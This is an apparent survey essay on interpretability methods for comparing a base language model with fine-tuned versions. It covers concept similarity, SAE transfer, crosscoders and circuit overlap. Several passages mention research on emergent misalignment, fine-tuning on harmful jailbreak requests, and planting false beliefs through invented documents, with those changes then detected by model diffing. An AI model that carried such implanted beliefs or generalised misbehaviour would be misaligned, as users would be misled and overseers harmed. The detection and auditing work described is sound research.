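In the 1990s, Fodor and Lepore disagreed with the philosopher Paul Churchland about what makes two people's concepts similar. Churchland proposed that a concept is a position in a space of properties, and that two concepts are similar if their positions are close. On this view, a concept depends on its inferential role, the set of conclusions a person draws from it. For example, placing "dog" high on a dimension for furriness amounts to making the inference from "dog" to "furry" part of the concept.

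Fodor and Lepore object that the proposal works only if both people's spaces have the same dimensions. Suppose you believe that Nebraska is about a thousand miles from Guadalajara, and I have never heard of Guadalajara. Your space has a dimension that mine lacks, and the theory has no rule for how much this matters. In another example, two people agree completely about how hard, dark and heavy rocks are, but one of them also thinks that rocks are more alive than turtles. Their concepts match on the three dimensions they share, yet it would be odd to call them similar. A match can therefore disappear when someone acquires a new belief. Fine-tuning creates the same problem when it adds an attribute such as "high-scoring" to elephants.

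The alternative is that a concept depends on what it tracks, the things in the world that cause a person to use it. Fodor and Lepore point out that Churchland needs this idea to explain what his dimensions represent, as when a dimension represents redness because red things cause activity along it. They ask why "dog" could not get its meaning from dogs in the same way, without any position in a space. If concepts worked this way, learning the distance from Nebraska to Guadalajara would not change a person's concept of Nebraska.

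The two views require different measurements. To test tracking, a researcher runs the original and fine-tuned models on the same texts and checks whether the feature is active on the same ones in both. To test inferential role, the researcher activates the feature in each model and compares the predictions that follow. The results can disagree if, for example, the fine-tuned model activates its elephant feature on exactly the same texts as the original but predicts text that describes elephants as small and brown. That model would have the old concept on the tracking view but a changed one on the inferential-role view. No experiment can decide between these descriptions, so a researcher who claims that a concept survived should state which test it passed.

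### Comparing distances instead of dimensions

Fodor and Lepore first raised the problem of mismatched dimensions in 1992. Laakso and Cottrell (1998), in *How Can I Know What You Think?*, replied that researchers don't need to match dimensions at all. Their method compares two networks in three steps:

1. Give both networks the same inputs and record the activations of their hidden units.
2. Within each network, measure the distance between the activations for every pair of inputs.
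3. Calculate the correlation between the two lists of distances.

If both networks place reds close together and far from blues, the correlation will be high, even if one network has three hidden units and the other has ten.

Laakso and Cottrell trained small networks to sort light measurements into five colours. Networks that received the data in the same format but started from different random weights had correlations above 0.87. In a second experiment, networks with three to ten hidden units had an average correlation of 0.93 when they received the same format, but only about 0.3 when the formats were very different. Laakso and Cottrell attributed the low correlation to shorter training.

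Rotating all the activations leaves every distance unchanged, so the method does not detect rotations. This is by design, and it is useful when comparing unrelated networks. After fine-tuning, however, the correlation could be 1 even if a rotation had made the base model's probes useless.

Calvo Garzon (1999), in *A Connectionist Defence of the Inscrutability Thesis*, objects that all of Laakso and Cottrell's networks learned from variations of the same data. Their experiments therefore could not test whether two networks share a concept when they have learned different background facts. He compares a dog breeder with someone who has met only a few dogs but can recognise one just as reliably. He also describes networks that learn to add two numbers between 0 and 0.5. One could learn from five evenly spaced examples, and another from 14 examples whose sums mostly fall between 0.2 and 0.4.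 He expects a low correlation between such networks, even if both learn to add, but he did not train them to check. Calvo Garzon (2003), in *Connectionist Semantics and the Collateral Information Challenge*, later made the same objection in a journal article.

A base model and its descendant also differ in their background facts, but a high correlation between their activations may only mean that fine-tuning left most activations unchanged. It would not show that the two models would have learned similar concepts from their different data.

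Neuroscientists now often compare brains and networks with a related method called representational similarity analysis. Dujmović, Bowers and colleagues show that it can mislead researchers about the mechanisms behind the representations. *Not all solutions are created equal* shows mathematically that in some linear networks, the training data fully determine how similar the hidden activations for any two inputs are. In others, the similarities also depend on which input weights the network happened to learn, so the similarities in two networks that compute the same function can be only weakly correlated.

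### Why small changes can add up to a different feature

The difference between similarity and identity matters when developers update a model repeatedly. If A is identical to B and B is identical to C, then A is identical to C. Similarity does not carry over like this, because things can be similar in different respects. Fodor and Lepore note that cats resemble leopards because both are felines, and leopards resemble explosions because both are dangerous, but cats do not resemble explosions.

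The same thing can happen to a feature direction even if we measure only one respect, its angle. Suppose that a developer fine-tunes a model eleven times, and each update turns the elephant direction until its cosine with the previous version is 0.99. That is a turn of about 8.1 degrees. If v is the old direction, the new one is:

0.99v + 0.14u

Here u is a unit vector perpendicular to v. The final result depends on how the choices of u are related:

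- **All updates turn the same way.** The angles add up to 11 × 8.1, or about 89 degrees, so the cosine between the first and last versions is about 0.01.
- **The turns are independent.** Each u is random, so on average it adds nothing along the original direction. The expected cosine is multiplied by 0.99 at each update, which gives 0.99¹¹, or about 0.90. That is an angle of about 26 degrees.

A test that accepted any cosine above 0.95 between consecutive versions would pass every update in both cases. The researcher can't tell the cases apart from consecutive cosines alone and has to compare the latest version with the original. Updates on similar data may turn a direction the same way more often than updates on unrelated data.

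Attention heads don't raise this difficulty, because a researcher can trace each one back to the base model across any number of updates. A feature direction can turn almost completely away from its original direction, and if the readouts turn with it, the model can keep responding to elephants as before. By the tracking test, the eleventh descendant would still have the base model's concept of an elephant, even though a probe along the original direction would recover only about 1% of the signal.

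## How are features matched between two versions of a model?

To measure how far fine-tuning rotated the elephant direction, a researcher must first know which direction in the fine-tuned model represents elephants. Unlike an attention head, a feature has no fixed position, and SAEs trained separately on the two versions would list their latents in different orders, so researchers have to match features directly rather than by position. The simplest method computes one cosine similarity per feature, while the most elaborate ones train a new dictionary on both models at once.

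### Comparing directions and whole spaces

A researcher can estimate the elephant direction in each model by subtracting its average activation on texts without elephants from its average on texts with them, using the same texts for both models. The cosine between the two estimates measures how far the direction has turned. This works without further adjustment because a fine-tuned model inherits its base model's coordinates. But the estimates also include correlated attributes such as greyness, and the method covers only the features that the researcher thought to label.

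A researcher can compare whole activations without labels by running a text through both models, taking the cosine between the two activations at each token, and averaging. But a single feature barely affects this average. Suppose an activation consists of 100 perpendicular features of equal strength, and fine-tuning moves "elephant" to a new direction perpendicular to all of them while leaving the other 99 alone. The cosine between the old and new elephant directions is 0, but the cosine between the two activations is still 0.99.

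Centered kernel alignment (CKA) is a widely used score for comparing whole activation spaces, and it doesn't require the two models to share coordinates. For each model, the researcher subtracts the average activation, then makes a table of the dot products between the activations for every pair of inputs. Linear CKA is the cosine between the two tables, treated as long vectors. Rotating either model's activation space doesn't change the score, which is also true of Laakso and Cottrell's correlation of distances.

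CKA can also miss a change in one concept. Suppose 100 independent features vary equally across the inputs, and one of them, the elephant direction, starts to respond to an unrelated set of texts. CKA is again about 0.99. In a real model the score would be even closer to 1, because elephants are rare in ordinary text and account for much less than a hundredth of the variation.

*Beyond Linear Concepts* (Specht, Krey and colleagues, 2026) tested how much detail such scores reveal by comparing the layers within each of nine models. A layer should resemble its immediate neighbours most. Linear CKA rated the best neighbour 1.3 standard deviations above the average layer, while a score based on separate concepts rated it 2.5 above. In Qwen3 8B, linear CKA showed two large blocks of similar layers and hid the finer structure between layers 6 and 36. The test compared layers, not versions, but a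 score that barely distinguishes layer 10 from layer 30 is unlikely to reveal what happened to one concept.

### Reusing the base model's dictionary

A researcher who has an SAE for the base model can run the fine-tuned model's activations through it. Each latent is then the same dictionary entry in both models, so no matching is necessary. The method assumes that the SAE's encoder still picks out the same features after fine-tuning.

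For some models, an SAE trained on the base version also works well on the chat version. Researchers tested this on Mistral 7B by replacing the chat version's middle-layer activations with ones rebuilt by an SAE. They scored predictive performance on a scale where 0% means setting the activations to zero and 100% means leaving them intact. The SAE trained on the base version scored 98.9%, and one trained on the chat version scored 99.0%. But the base SAE explained only 61% of the variance in the chat activations, against 69% for the chat SAE, so good predictions don't guarantee that every feature survived the transfer. The results also exclude activations with extreme lengths (fewer than 1%), which the transferred SAEs could not rebuild. The transfer failed for the first Gemma 2B model, whose base and chat weights differed by an unusually large amount.

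Chopra (2026), in *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning*, examined the latents directly. Chopra started with Gemma 3 1B IT, which Google had already trained to follow instructions, and fine-tuned separate copies on 2,000 examples each of logical inference (MultiNLI), school mathematics (GSM8K) and harmful requests (WildJailbreak). Chopra fine-tuned a fourth copy on 50 examples to call software tools, then ran held-out texts through the original and fine-tuned models and passed both sets of activations through the original model's SAE, which has 262,144 latents at each layer. The table gives the cosines after 2,000 examples for the raw activations, followed by those for the latents.

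| Task | Layer 7 | Layer 13 | Layer 22 |
|---|---|---|---|
| MultiNLI | 0.996 / 0.874 | 0.992 / 0.830 | 0.960 / 0.557 |
| GSM8K | 0.996 / 0.894 | 0.993 / 0.909 | 0.968 / 0.708 |
| WildJailbreak | 0.998 / 0.898 | 0.996 / 0.883 | 0.980 / 0.707 |

Chopra concludes that what the model represents changed a lot even though its raw activations stayed stable. Since the SAE is frozen, any change in its latents must come from the model, but the size of that change also depends on how the SAE turns activations into latents.

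Raw cosines can stay high despite large changes. Suppose that every activation contains a component shared by all texts and 4.9 times as long as the part specific to the text. If fine-tuning replaced the specific part with a perpendicular one of the same length, the cosine would still be about 0.96. The Gemma SAEs subtract a fixed vector before computing their latents, which may remove much of the shared component and make the change easier to detect.

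The SAE can also exaggerate a small change, because it sets each latent to zero unless its strength passes a threshold. For example, suppose ten latents each have a strength of 1 and a threshold of 0.9. If fine-tuning lowers five of the strengths to 0.85, the cosine similarity between the old and new strengths is 0.997 before the threshold applies. Afterwards it is only 0.71, because those five latents have dropped to zero.

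To separate these explanations, one could add random noise to the original model's activations until their cosine with the clean ones was 0.96, then measure the latents. If the latents' cosine also fell to about 0.56, the SAE would account for most of the gap. Chopra reports no such control. The latent cosine did fall steadily during training, from 0.74 after 400 MultiNLI examples to 0.56 after 2,000, as it would if the model were really changing more and more. But the choice of SAE affected which latents seemed to change. In the tool-calling model, 42.5% of the disrupted latents at layer 22 concerned unrelated trivia when the SAE had 16,384 latents, compared with 12% for the largest SAE. The model has clearly changed, but the latent cosine of 0.56 does not measure what share of its features survived.

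The base model's dictionary may also lack a latent for a feature that appears only after fine-tuning. In *What We Learned Trying to Diff Base and Chat Models*, Dumas, Minder and Nanda (2025) used a base SAE to look for latents specific to the chat version of Gemma 2 2B, but could not interpret the ones they found. They suggest that the two versions may differ too much for this method, or that their SAE was too small. OpenAI researchers had more success with a similar approach in studying emergent misalignment, in which a model trained on narrowly harmful data starts to behave badly in general.

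Chen, Merullo and colleagues (2025), in *Transferring Linear Features Across Language Models With Model Stitching*, moved probes and SAEs between models of different sizes using an affine map, which multiplies an activation by a matrix and adds a fixed vector. They found that the transferred probes can perform about as well as probes trained directly on the target model. Their method assumes that features are organised similarly in the two models.

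A researcher comparing a base model with its descendant can test the old probe both with and without a map between the two models' activations. If the probe works without the map, the old direction still reads the feature. If it works only with the map, the feature is still readable, but its direction has changed. Testing only with the map would hide this change, because the map corrects for it.

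### One-to-one matching

A researcher who has a separate list of concepts for each model can match the two lists one to one. The researcher scores every possible pair by how different its two concepts are, and the Hungarian algorithm finds the set of pairs with the lowest total score. Fine-tuning may add or remove concepts, so the researcher can also give each concept a dummy partner with a fixed score. A concept then stays unmatched if every real partner is too different from it.

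Specht and colleagues used this method on Tulu 3 8B. The research institute AI2 made this model by fine-tuning Llama-3.1-8B in three stages, first on example answers, then on preferences between answers, and finally with reinforcement learning. For each layer of each version, Specht and colleagues grouped the activations of 100,000 tokens into clusters of at least 50 and treated each cluster as a concept, whether or not it lay along one direction.

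The overall alignment score compares how strongly the two models group each pair of tokens together. It stayed above 0.8 across all training stages. The largest change came between the base model and the version trained on example answers, and alignment dropped noticeably from layer 14 to layer 15. Many pairs of tokens are unrelated in both models regardless of what happens to any one concept, so a score of 0.8 doesn't mean that four-fifths of the concepts survived.

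The matches varied in quality. At layer 14, the algorithm matched a concept labelled "month names" in the first fine-tuned version with one that had the same label in the second. At layer 15, it matched "name beginnings" with "equality symbols", which by its measure was an even closer match than the month names. When Specht and colleagues compared the base model with the final version at layer 31, both had a concept labelled "year numbers", but the algorithm left both unmatched. Another language model wrote these labels from a few tokens and sentences, so some may be wrong.

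The method's cost formula may also produce false matches. The cost of matching two concepts is half the share of token pairs that one concept separates and the other does not. Suppose that two concepts contain 50 tokens each, with none in common, and that every token belongs to a concept either fully or not at all. With 100,000 tokens, the concepts differ on only about 0.2% of pairs, so the cost of matching them is 0.001. The cost of leaving a concept unmatched is 0.0025, so the algorithm would pair these two unrelated concepts rather than leave them unmatched. Jaccard overlap would avoid this problem because it counts only the tokens that belong to at least one of the two concepts, so it would be 0 here.

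One-to-one matching cannot represent a concept that splits into several, even with a better way to score matches. If fine-tuning taught a model to distinguish African from Asian elephants, only one of the two new concepts could match the old "elephant" concept.

### Crosscoders

A crosscoder learns a single dictionary for both models, so there are no separate lists to match. It takes both models' activations at the same layer and token and computes one strength, fᵢ, for each latent. It then rebuilds each model's activation from these strengths and that model's own directions. Mishra-Sharma, Bricken and colleagues, in *Insights on Crosscoder Model Diffing*, give the standard training loss:

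loss = (base error)² + (fine-tuned error)² + λ Σ fᵢ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

Each error is the distance between a real activation and the rebuilt one. The vectors dᵢ,base and dᵢ,ft are the latent's directions in the two models, and ‖d‖ is the length of d. The last term, an L1 penalty, increases the loss for every active latent, so training favours descriptions that use few of them. The number λ sets the strength of this penalty.

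The lengths indicate which model uses a latent:

relative decoder norm = ‖dᵢ,ft‖ ÷ (‖dᵢ,base‖ + ‖dᵢ,ft‖)

A value near 0.5 means the latent is shared. A value near 1 means the latent helps reconstruct only the fine-tuned model's activations, and a value near 0 means it helps reconstruct only the base model's. Researchers call latents at the two extremes exclusive. For shared latents, the cosine between dᵢ,base and dᵢ,ft measures how much the feature's direction has changed.

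Mishra-Sharma and colleagues compared a base model similar to a small Claude 3 Sonnet with a fine-tuned version. The relative norms clustered around 0, 0.5 and 1. The cosines of the shared latents peaked near 1, but some were much lower and a few were negative. In artificial data with known features, larger rotations of the shared features produced lower cosines, which supports the interpretation that a low cosine means a feature has changed direction. In the real models, the latents with low cosines often responded to a single token in a specific context.

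### When a shared concept looks new

*Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (Minder, Dumas and colleagues, 2025) shows that the L1 penalty can make a concept look exclusive to one model when both models have it. An exclusive latent therefore may not be a concept that fine-tuning has created or destroyed. The paper identifies two ways this happens: complete shrinkage and latent decoupling.

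Complete shrinkage happens when the penalty reduces a weak direction to zero. Suppose that an elephant feature contributes 1 unit to the fine-tuned model's activation and 0.2 to the base model's, and that λ is 0.5. With the latent's strength fixed at 1, a base direction of length w adds (0.2 − w)² + 0.5w to the loss. The best length is 0, because any greater length increases the penalty more than it reduces the error. The best length for the fine-tuned direction is 0.75, so the relative norm is 1 even though the base model represents elephants too.

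In latent decoupling, the crosscoder represents one concept with separate latents for the two models. A shared latent with two directions of length 1 and a strength of f adds λf(1 + 1), or 2λf, to the sparsity penalty. A base-only latent and a fine-tuned-only latent add λf each, for the same total. The penalty therefore doesn't favor the shared latent. If the formula used the length of the two directions joined into one vector, instead of the sum of their lengths, the shared latent would add only 1.41λf.

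A crosscoder can easily split a concept into separate latents for each model, especially if the fine-tuned model uses the concept in new contexts. In the earlier example, the fine-tuned model learns to use its elephant direction for mammoths too. A shared latent has one strength for both models, so it can't be active for only the fine-tuned model on a text about mammoths. The crosscoder could learn a base-only latent for elephants and a fine-tuned-only latent for elephants and mammoths, or a shared latent for elephants and a fine-tuned-only latent for mammoths. The L1 penalty is the same for both options, but only the second shows that the models share a concept of elephants.

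Evidence for such splits comes from both real and artificial data. Minder and colleagues found pairs of base-only and chat-only latents whose directions had a cosine of 1. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues generated artificial activations in which the two models had the same features but used some of them at different times. The crosscoder represented each feature used at different times with two latents, one exclusive to each model. This may be why they found almost equal numbers of exclusive latents in real base and fine-tuned models, and why those latents often responded to similar texts.

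### Latent scaling and BatchTopK

To find false exclusives, Minder and colleagues developed latent scaling. They take a latent that appears to be chat-only and ask what multiple of its chat direction best fits each model's data. Their post with Nanda gives the simplest version, which uses the activations themselves:

ν = β_base ÷ β_chat

Here β is the best-fitting multiple for each model. Suppose the latent has strengths of 1 and 2 on two texts and a direction of length 1. If the chat activations along that direction are 1 and 2, β_chat is 1. If the base activations are 0.4 and 0.8, β_base is 0.4, so ν is 0.4. A ν near 0 means the feature really is specific to the chat model, while a ν near 1 means both models have it.

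The paper calculates two such ratios because each artefact leaves the concept in a different place. Complete shrinkage leaves it in the base error, the part of the base activation that the crosscoder failed to rebuild. Decoupling leaves it in the rebuilt base activation, because other latents supply it. Minder and colleagues count a latent as truly chat-specific if its error ratio is below 0.2 and its reconstruction ratio is below 0.5.

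At layer 13 of the base and chat versions of Gemma 2 2B, the standard crosscoder produced 3,176 latents that looked chat-only, but most of them failed this test. Some had error ratios of up to about 0.5, and many had reconstruction ratios like those of shared latents.

The proposed remedy, BatchTopK, replaces the L1 penalty with a fixed budget of active latents. If a batch contains n texts and the budget is k latents per text, the crosscoder keeps the n × k strongest latent activations across the batch and sets the others to zero. Without a penalty on the length of a direction, nothing pushes a weak direction in the base model to zero. Wherever both models represent a concept, splitting it between two latents now uses two places in the budget, while a shared latent uses one.

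When the BatchTopK crosscoder was limited to 100 latents per text, most of its chat-only latents were truly chat-specific. Their error ratios were close to zero, and their reconstruction ratios did not overlap with those of shared latents. They were also easier to interpret. One responded when a user stated something false, such as that the Eiffel Tower is in Texas, but not when the user said it was in Paris.

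Minder and colleagues then checked whether the latents affected behaviour. They added some of them to the base model's activations, passed the result through the chat model's later layers, and measured the KL divergence from the chat model's real predictions. For the BatchTopK crosscoder, they took the 3,176 latents with the most chat-specific norms and split them into halves. On the early tokens of an answer, the more chat-specific half closed 50% of the gap between the models, and the other half closed 6%. For the L1 crosscoder, the half ranked as less chat-specific by norm closed more of the gap. Relative norms are therefore useful evidence with BatchTopK, but with an L1 penalty they need a check such as latent scaling.

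BatchTopK does not solve the mammoth problem. It favours a shared latent for elephants but still needs an exclusive latent for mammoths, even if both lie along the same direction. Minder and colleagues acknowledge that their method cannot distinguish a new concept from an old one that is active on different texts. Comparing the exclusive latent's direction with the base directions of shared latents would at least flag exclusive latents that are likely to represent old concepts.

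The crosscoder also misses much of the difference between the models. When Dumas and colleagues tested its reconstructed activations and its reconstruction errors separately across whole answers, each recovered about 60% of the gap. An ordinary SAE that they trained on the difference between the chat and base activations recovered 88%. Such an SAE is better at finding what changed, but it does not match features. For example, a latent for a change in the elephant direction would not identify the base feature that had moved.

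### Finding small changes

Crosscoders also favour shared latents, because one shared latent reduces the error in both models. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues argue that when the dictionary is too small for all the features, an exclusive latent has to combine several of them to be worth including. In their real models, exclusive latents were active about ten times as often as shared ones, and many responded to apparently unrelated texts. They reduced the problem by designating about 10,000 of 250,000 latents as shared, with identical directions in both models and a much lower penalty.

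Jiralerspong and Bricken (2026), in *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders*, reserve some latents for each model and force their directions in the other model to be zero. On artificial data, these dedicated latents recovered more of the features truly exclusive to one model than a standard crosscoder did, but usually with more false positives. That may be a good tradeoff for a safety audit, where missing a dangerous feature is worse than checking a harmless one. The method is less suitable for deciding whether a concept survived, because the researcher fixes the number of exclusive latents before training, so the crosscoder will have them even if the two models are identical.

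A developer who teaches a model one new fact may change very little else, which makes the change hard for a standard crosscoder to find. Kassem, Jiralerspong and colleagues (2026), in *Delta-Crosscoder*, add a term to the loss for this case:

delta loss = ‖(h_ft − h_base) − Σ fᵢ (dᵢ,ft − dᵢ,base)‖²

Kassem and colleagues sum only over the 80% of latents that they do not designate as shared. These latents must therefore account for the difference between the two activations, even if that difference is too small to matter much in the ordinary errors. They also have each model answer 100,000 prompts, then run both models on both sets of answers. Text written by the fine-tuned model is more likely to contain traces of what it learned.

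Kassem and colleagues tested the method on ten models with known changes. Two were Llama models of 8 billion parameters that had learned false facts from invented documents, one about voters' views on a Kansas abortion amendment and the other about baking cakes at 450°F. In each, one latent accounted for most of the change. The cake latent responded most strongly to texts about baking, ovens and temperatures. When they steered the fine-tuned model by adding this latent's direction to its activations, the model mentioned baking in answers to unrelated questions.

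They also steered the base model, which then agreed that professional bakers recommend preheating the oven to 450°F. It had correctly denied this without steering. The base model's later layers could evidently use the direction even though fine-tuning had not changed them. This doesn't show that the base model already contained the false belief. The added vector may have carried the claim itself, since "450" was among the tokens that most activated the latent.

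The Delta-Crosscoder found a latent with the expected effects in all ten models. A crosscoder with designated shared latents succeeded in six, including the Kansas model but not the cake model. A BatchTopK crosscoder with a budget of 400 succeeded in four, and one with a budget of 200 in four or five (the paper gives both counts). Neither BatchTopK version found a latent for either false fact.

Kassem and colleagues also checked whether the new loss produces false differences. They trained a Delta-Crosscoder on two identical copies of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, and the relative norms of all the non-shared latents fell between 0.492 and 0.506. This is good evidence that the loss doesn't produce false exclusives when nothing has changed, but it doesn't cover the harder case in which fine-tuning changes some concepts but not others.

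### What does a matched latent prove?

A shared latent with a cosine near 1 shows that similar directions help to rebuild both models' activations on the same texts. It is weaker evidence that both models use the feature on the same texts, because the crosscoder computes a single strength from both activations together, so the strengths match by construction. A researcher can test whether both models use the feature on the same texts by computing the strength from each model's activation alone, or by repeating latent scaling on separate groups of texts, such as texts about elephants and texts about mammoths.

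A match can also hide a new attribute. In the three-attribute example, an elephant's activation is g + b + m in the base model and g + b + m + s after fine-tuning adds "high-scoring". A crosscoder could represent this with one elephant latent whose directions in the two models have lengths of 1.73 and 2 and a cosine of 0.87. It could also use an elephant latent that is the same in both models, plus a latent for s that is exclusive to the fine-tuned model. Both options reconstruct the activations exactly, but the L1 penalty is 3.73λ for the single latent and 4.46λ for the pair. BatchTopK, which limits the number of active latents, also favours the single latent. The new attribute could then appear only as a small change in the direction of a latent whose relative norm, 0.54, is well within the shared range.

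A crosscoder also doesn't measure how later parts of the model read a feature. Fine-tuning could leave the elephant direction unchanged but alter the weights of a later attention head that reads it, and the latent would still match perfectly. Mishra-Sharma and colleagues consider it an open challenge to show that differences between crosscoder features reflect differences in how the models process information.

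Steering both models along a matched latent gives some evidence of how each model uses it. Kassem and colleagues did this with a Qwen 2.5 7B model that had learned to prefer cats by training on number sequences. When they subtracted the latent's direction, the fine-tuned model stopped favouring cats and said it had no favourite animal. When they added the direction to the base model, it expressed affection for animals in general, including dogs and elephants. The direction affected both models, but apparently not in the same way. A cleaner comparison would add the same amount of the direction to both models on the same prompts. If the answers still differed, researchers would have to trace which heads and MLP blocks read the direction in each model.

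## How are circuits matched between two versions of a model?

Researchers first trace which heads and MLP blocks produce a behaviour in each version of a model, which gives them two circuits to compare. Fine-tuning leaves every component in its original position, so they can count the components that appear in both circuits. But a component can belong to both and do a different job in each, so researchers also run one version's circuit in the other, or copy activations between the two versions.

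### Counting shared heads and edges

A circuit search usually starts by ranking edges. Even GPT-2 small has 32,491 of them, and patching each one separately is slow. Edge attribution patching (EAP) estimates the effects from gradients, which measure how much the model's error would change after a tiny change in an activation. It uses a clean prompt, such as "The keys on the cabinet", and a corrupted prompt that needs a different answer, such as "The key on the cabinet". The score of an edge from component u to component v is a dot product:

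score = (u's corrupted output − u's clean output) · (gradient of the error with respect to v's input)

The gradient can be close to zero at the clean prompt even when a larger change would alter the answer. *Have Faith in Faithfulness* (Hanna, Pezzelle and Belinkov, 2024) therefore averages the gradient over several points between the two prompts. Several later studies use this method, called EAP-IG. The researcher then ranks the edges by the size of their scores and keeps the top ones.

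The usual measure of how much two circuits have in common is:

Jaccard overlap = edges in both circuits ÷ edges in at least one of them

*Rewired or Gated?* (Pandere, Ranka and colleagues, 2026) compares Qwen-2.5-3B with its instruction-tuned descendant on prompts that contradict a fact, such as "Lionel Messi plays the sport of basketball". Of the 50 highest-scoring edges in each model, 28 appear in both lists. The lists contain 50 + 50 − 28 = 72 different edges, so the Jaccard overlap is 28/72, or 0.39. This is lower than the fraction of edges each circuit shares with the other, which is 28/50, or 56%. For circuits of equal size that share a fraction s of their edges, the Jaccard overlap is s/(2 − s), so two circuits must share two-thirds of their edges to score 0.5.

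The overlap in Qwen is far above chance. The models in this study have between 87,000 and 390,000 edges. Even with 87,000, two random sets of 50 edges would share only about 0.03 edges on average (50 × 50 ÷ 87,000).

But even circuits for unrelated tasks often overlap more than chance would predict. When Hanna and colleagues compared GPT-2 small's circuits for nine tasks, unrelated tasks had a Jaccard overlap of about 0.25 for nodes, and often 0.05 to 0.15 for edges. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (Hanna, Belinkov and Pezzelle, 2025) found a median edge overlap of 0.11 between tasks in five models of 2 to 8 billion parameters, and nearly all the overlaps were significantly above chance. A stricter baseline for a fine-tuned model is therefore the overlap between circuits for unrelated tasks in the base model. Researchers also need an estimate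 of the highest realistic score, because *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* and *Mechanistic Interpretability as Statistical Estimation* (2025) both show that repeated searches of one unchanged model select different edges.

Overlap is often higher for heads than for edges, because two circuits can connect the same heads differently. In *Circuit Claims Depend on What Is Extracted and How It Is Compared* (2026), pairs of models trained from different random seeds scored about 0.53 when compared on their top ten edges and about 0.87 on their top ten heads. An overlap of 80% therefore means little unless both the measure and the kind of part are specified.

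### Why size and cut-off change the score

The number of edges a researcher keeps can change the conclusion. For the Qwen pair, the Jaccard overlap was 0.67 for the top 10 edges, 0.39 for the top 50 and 0.35 for the top 1,000. Pandere and colleagues had decided in advance to use 50 edges, and to call an overlap above 0.6 high and one below 0.3 low. With 10 edges, the overlap would have counted as high instead of intermediate. Fixing the number of edges in advance prevents researchers from choosing the most convenient result, but it does not show that 50 is the right number.

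When the lists are short, a single head can also change the score a lot. Two lists of ten heads have a Jaccard overlap of 0.54 if they share seven heads, 0.67 if they share eight and 0.82 if they share nine, so one head can move a comparison across the 0.6 threshold.

Another problem is that the Jaccard overlap can't exceed the size of the smaller circuit divided by the size of the larger. Researchers often keep adding edges until a circuit reaches a fixed faithfulness, such as 85%, and one model may need many more edges than another to reach it. In the box task, for example, Prakash and colleagues found circuits of 72 heads in Llama-7B and 175 heads in each of its two arithmetic-tuned descendants. Even if all 72 heads reappeared among the 175, the overlap would be only 72/175, or 0.41.

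Recall, the share of one circuit that appears in the other, avoids this limit. In the same example, the larger circuit's recall of the smaller one would be 100%. But a large circuit also includes more edges by chance. *Circuit Condensation* (2026) explains that a circuit with a third of a model's edges would contain, on average, a third of any random set of edges. A recall of 40% would be only slightly better than chance for that circuit, but strong evidence of a match for a circuit with 1% of the edges.

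Researchers can avoid choosing a cut-off for edges by comparing the rankings of all of them. Sun (2025), in *Circuit Stability Characterizes Language Model Generalization*, calls a full set of edge scores a soft circuit and compares two of them with Spearman's correlation, which is 1 when the rankings are identical. Sun applied this method in Gemma 2 2B to 64 kinds of addition problem that differed in how many digits the two numbers had. Sun still needed a threshold for the correlation to decide which kinds used "the same" circuit. A threshold of 0.4 put all 64 in one family, 0.6 gave about five families, and thresholds close to 1 put each kind in its own family.

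A correlation over all edges also gives a lot of weight to edges that barely affect the answer, so it can miss differences among the edges that matter most. Pandere and colleagues tested three pairs of base and instruction-tuned models. The correlations were almost the same, from 0.69 to 0.72, but the Jaccard overlaps for the top 50 edges ranged from 0.39 to 0.61.

The main weakness of overlap, whatever the measure or cut-off, is that an edge can stay on the list while the information it carries changes. *Circuit Condensation* presents a method that trains a model further so that a behaviour depends on fewer edges. Most of the edges that remained had ranked highly in the original model, but the paper acknowledges that this cannot establish that they still perform the same computation.

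### Running one version's circuit in the other

Cross-faithfulness measures whether a circuit found in one model is enough to produce the behaviour in another. To test a base model's circuit in its descendant, a researcher would:

1. Find the circuit in the base model and list its edges.
2. Run the descendant on a clean prompt, but replace what every edge outside the list carries with its value from a corrupted prompt.
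3. Measure the behaviour on a scale where 0 is the fully corrupted descendant and 1 is the intact descendant.
4. Repeat the test with the descendant's own circuit and with random circuits of the same size.
5. Find a circuit in the descendant and test it in the base model.

The descendant uses its own weights throughout, and only the list of edges comes from the base model. Suppose the right answer's logit is 5 higher than the wrong answer's in the intact descendant, and 3 lower in the fully corrupted one. If it is 3 higher with only the base circuit intact, the cross-faithfulness is (3 + 3)/(5 + 3), or 0.75. The base circuit is almost as good as the descendant's own circuit if the latter scores 0.78, but is missing something important if the latter scores 1.

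The overlap between two versions' circuits does not reliably predict how well one version's circuit will work in the other. Owusu, Wiegreffe and Feldman (2026), in *Localizing Anchoring Pathways in Language Models*, studied how an irrelevant number in a prompt shifts a model's answer towards it. The circuits of Qwen2.5-7B and its instruction-tuned version shared about two-thirds of their edges, but in one test the base model's faithfulness fell from 0.917 with its own circuit to 0.291 with the tuned version's.

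More systematic evidence comes from different tasks in a single model. For each of nine tasks in GPT-2 small, Hanna and colleagues took the smallest circuit they had found with a faithfulness of at least 85% and ran it on every other task. One task was to name the country that has a given capital, and another was to name the category a word belongs to, as in "diamonds, and other gems". The circuits for these two tasks had a node overlap of 0.58. The category circuit scored 0.61 on capitals, but the capital circuit scored only 0.2 on categories. A symmetric measure such as Jaccard could not have predicted both results, because it gives the same value in both directions.

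The category circuit was much larger than the others, which may explain why it worked better on other tasks. Size is also why step 4 matters when comparing model versions, since a circuit that included every edge would have perfect faithfulness in any model.

Across all pairs of tasks, overlap correlated with cross-faithfulness at 0.86 for nodes and 0.83 for edges. Much of this correlation comes from pairs of circuits with almost nothing in common, which rarely work on each other's tasks. In the middle of the range, overlap was a weak predictor. Two tasks that involved choosing a larger number had a node overlap of 0.64, close to that of capitals and categories, and each circuit worked well on the other's task.

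Counting shared edges gives every edge equal weight, although some matter much more than others. In GPT-2 small, the edge from the input embeddings to the first MLP block is often essential. Suppose two 50-edge circuits share 49 edges, and the first circuit's remaining edge is the only one in either circuit that brings in information about the prompt. Their Jaccard overlap is 49/51, or 0.96, but the second circuit may have a faithfulness near zero.

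The two measures can lead to different conclusions about how a model is organised. Hanna and colleagues (2025) compared tasks about the form of language, such as making a verb agree with its subject, with tasks that require reasoning or knowledge. Circuits for two form tasks had a median edge overlap of 0.15, barely more than the 0.11 between a form task and a knowledge or reasoning task. This low overlap suggests that the model has no common mechanism for form, but it may have one, because the form circuits worked better on other form tasks than on knowledge or reasoning tasks.

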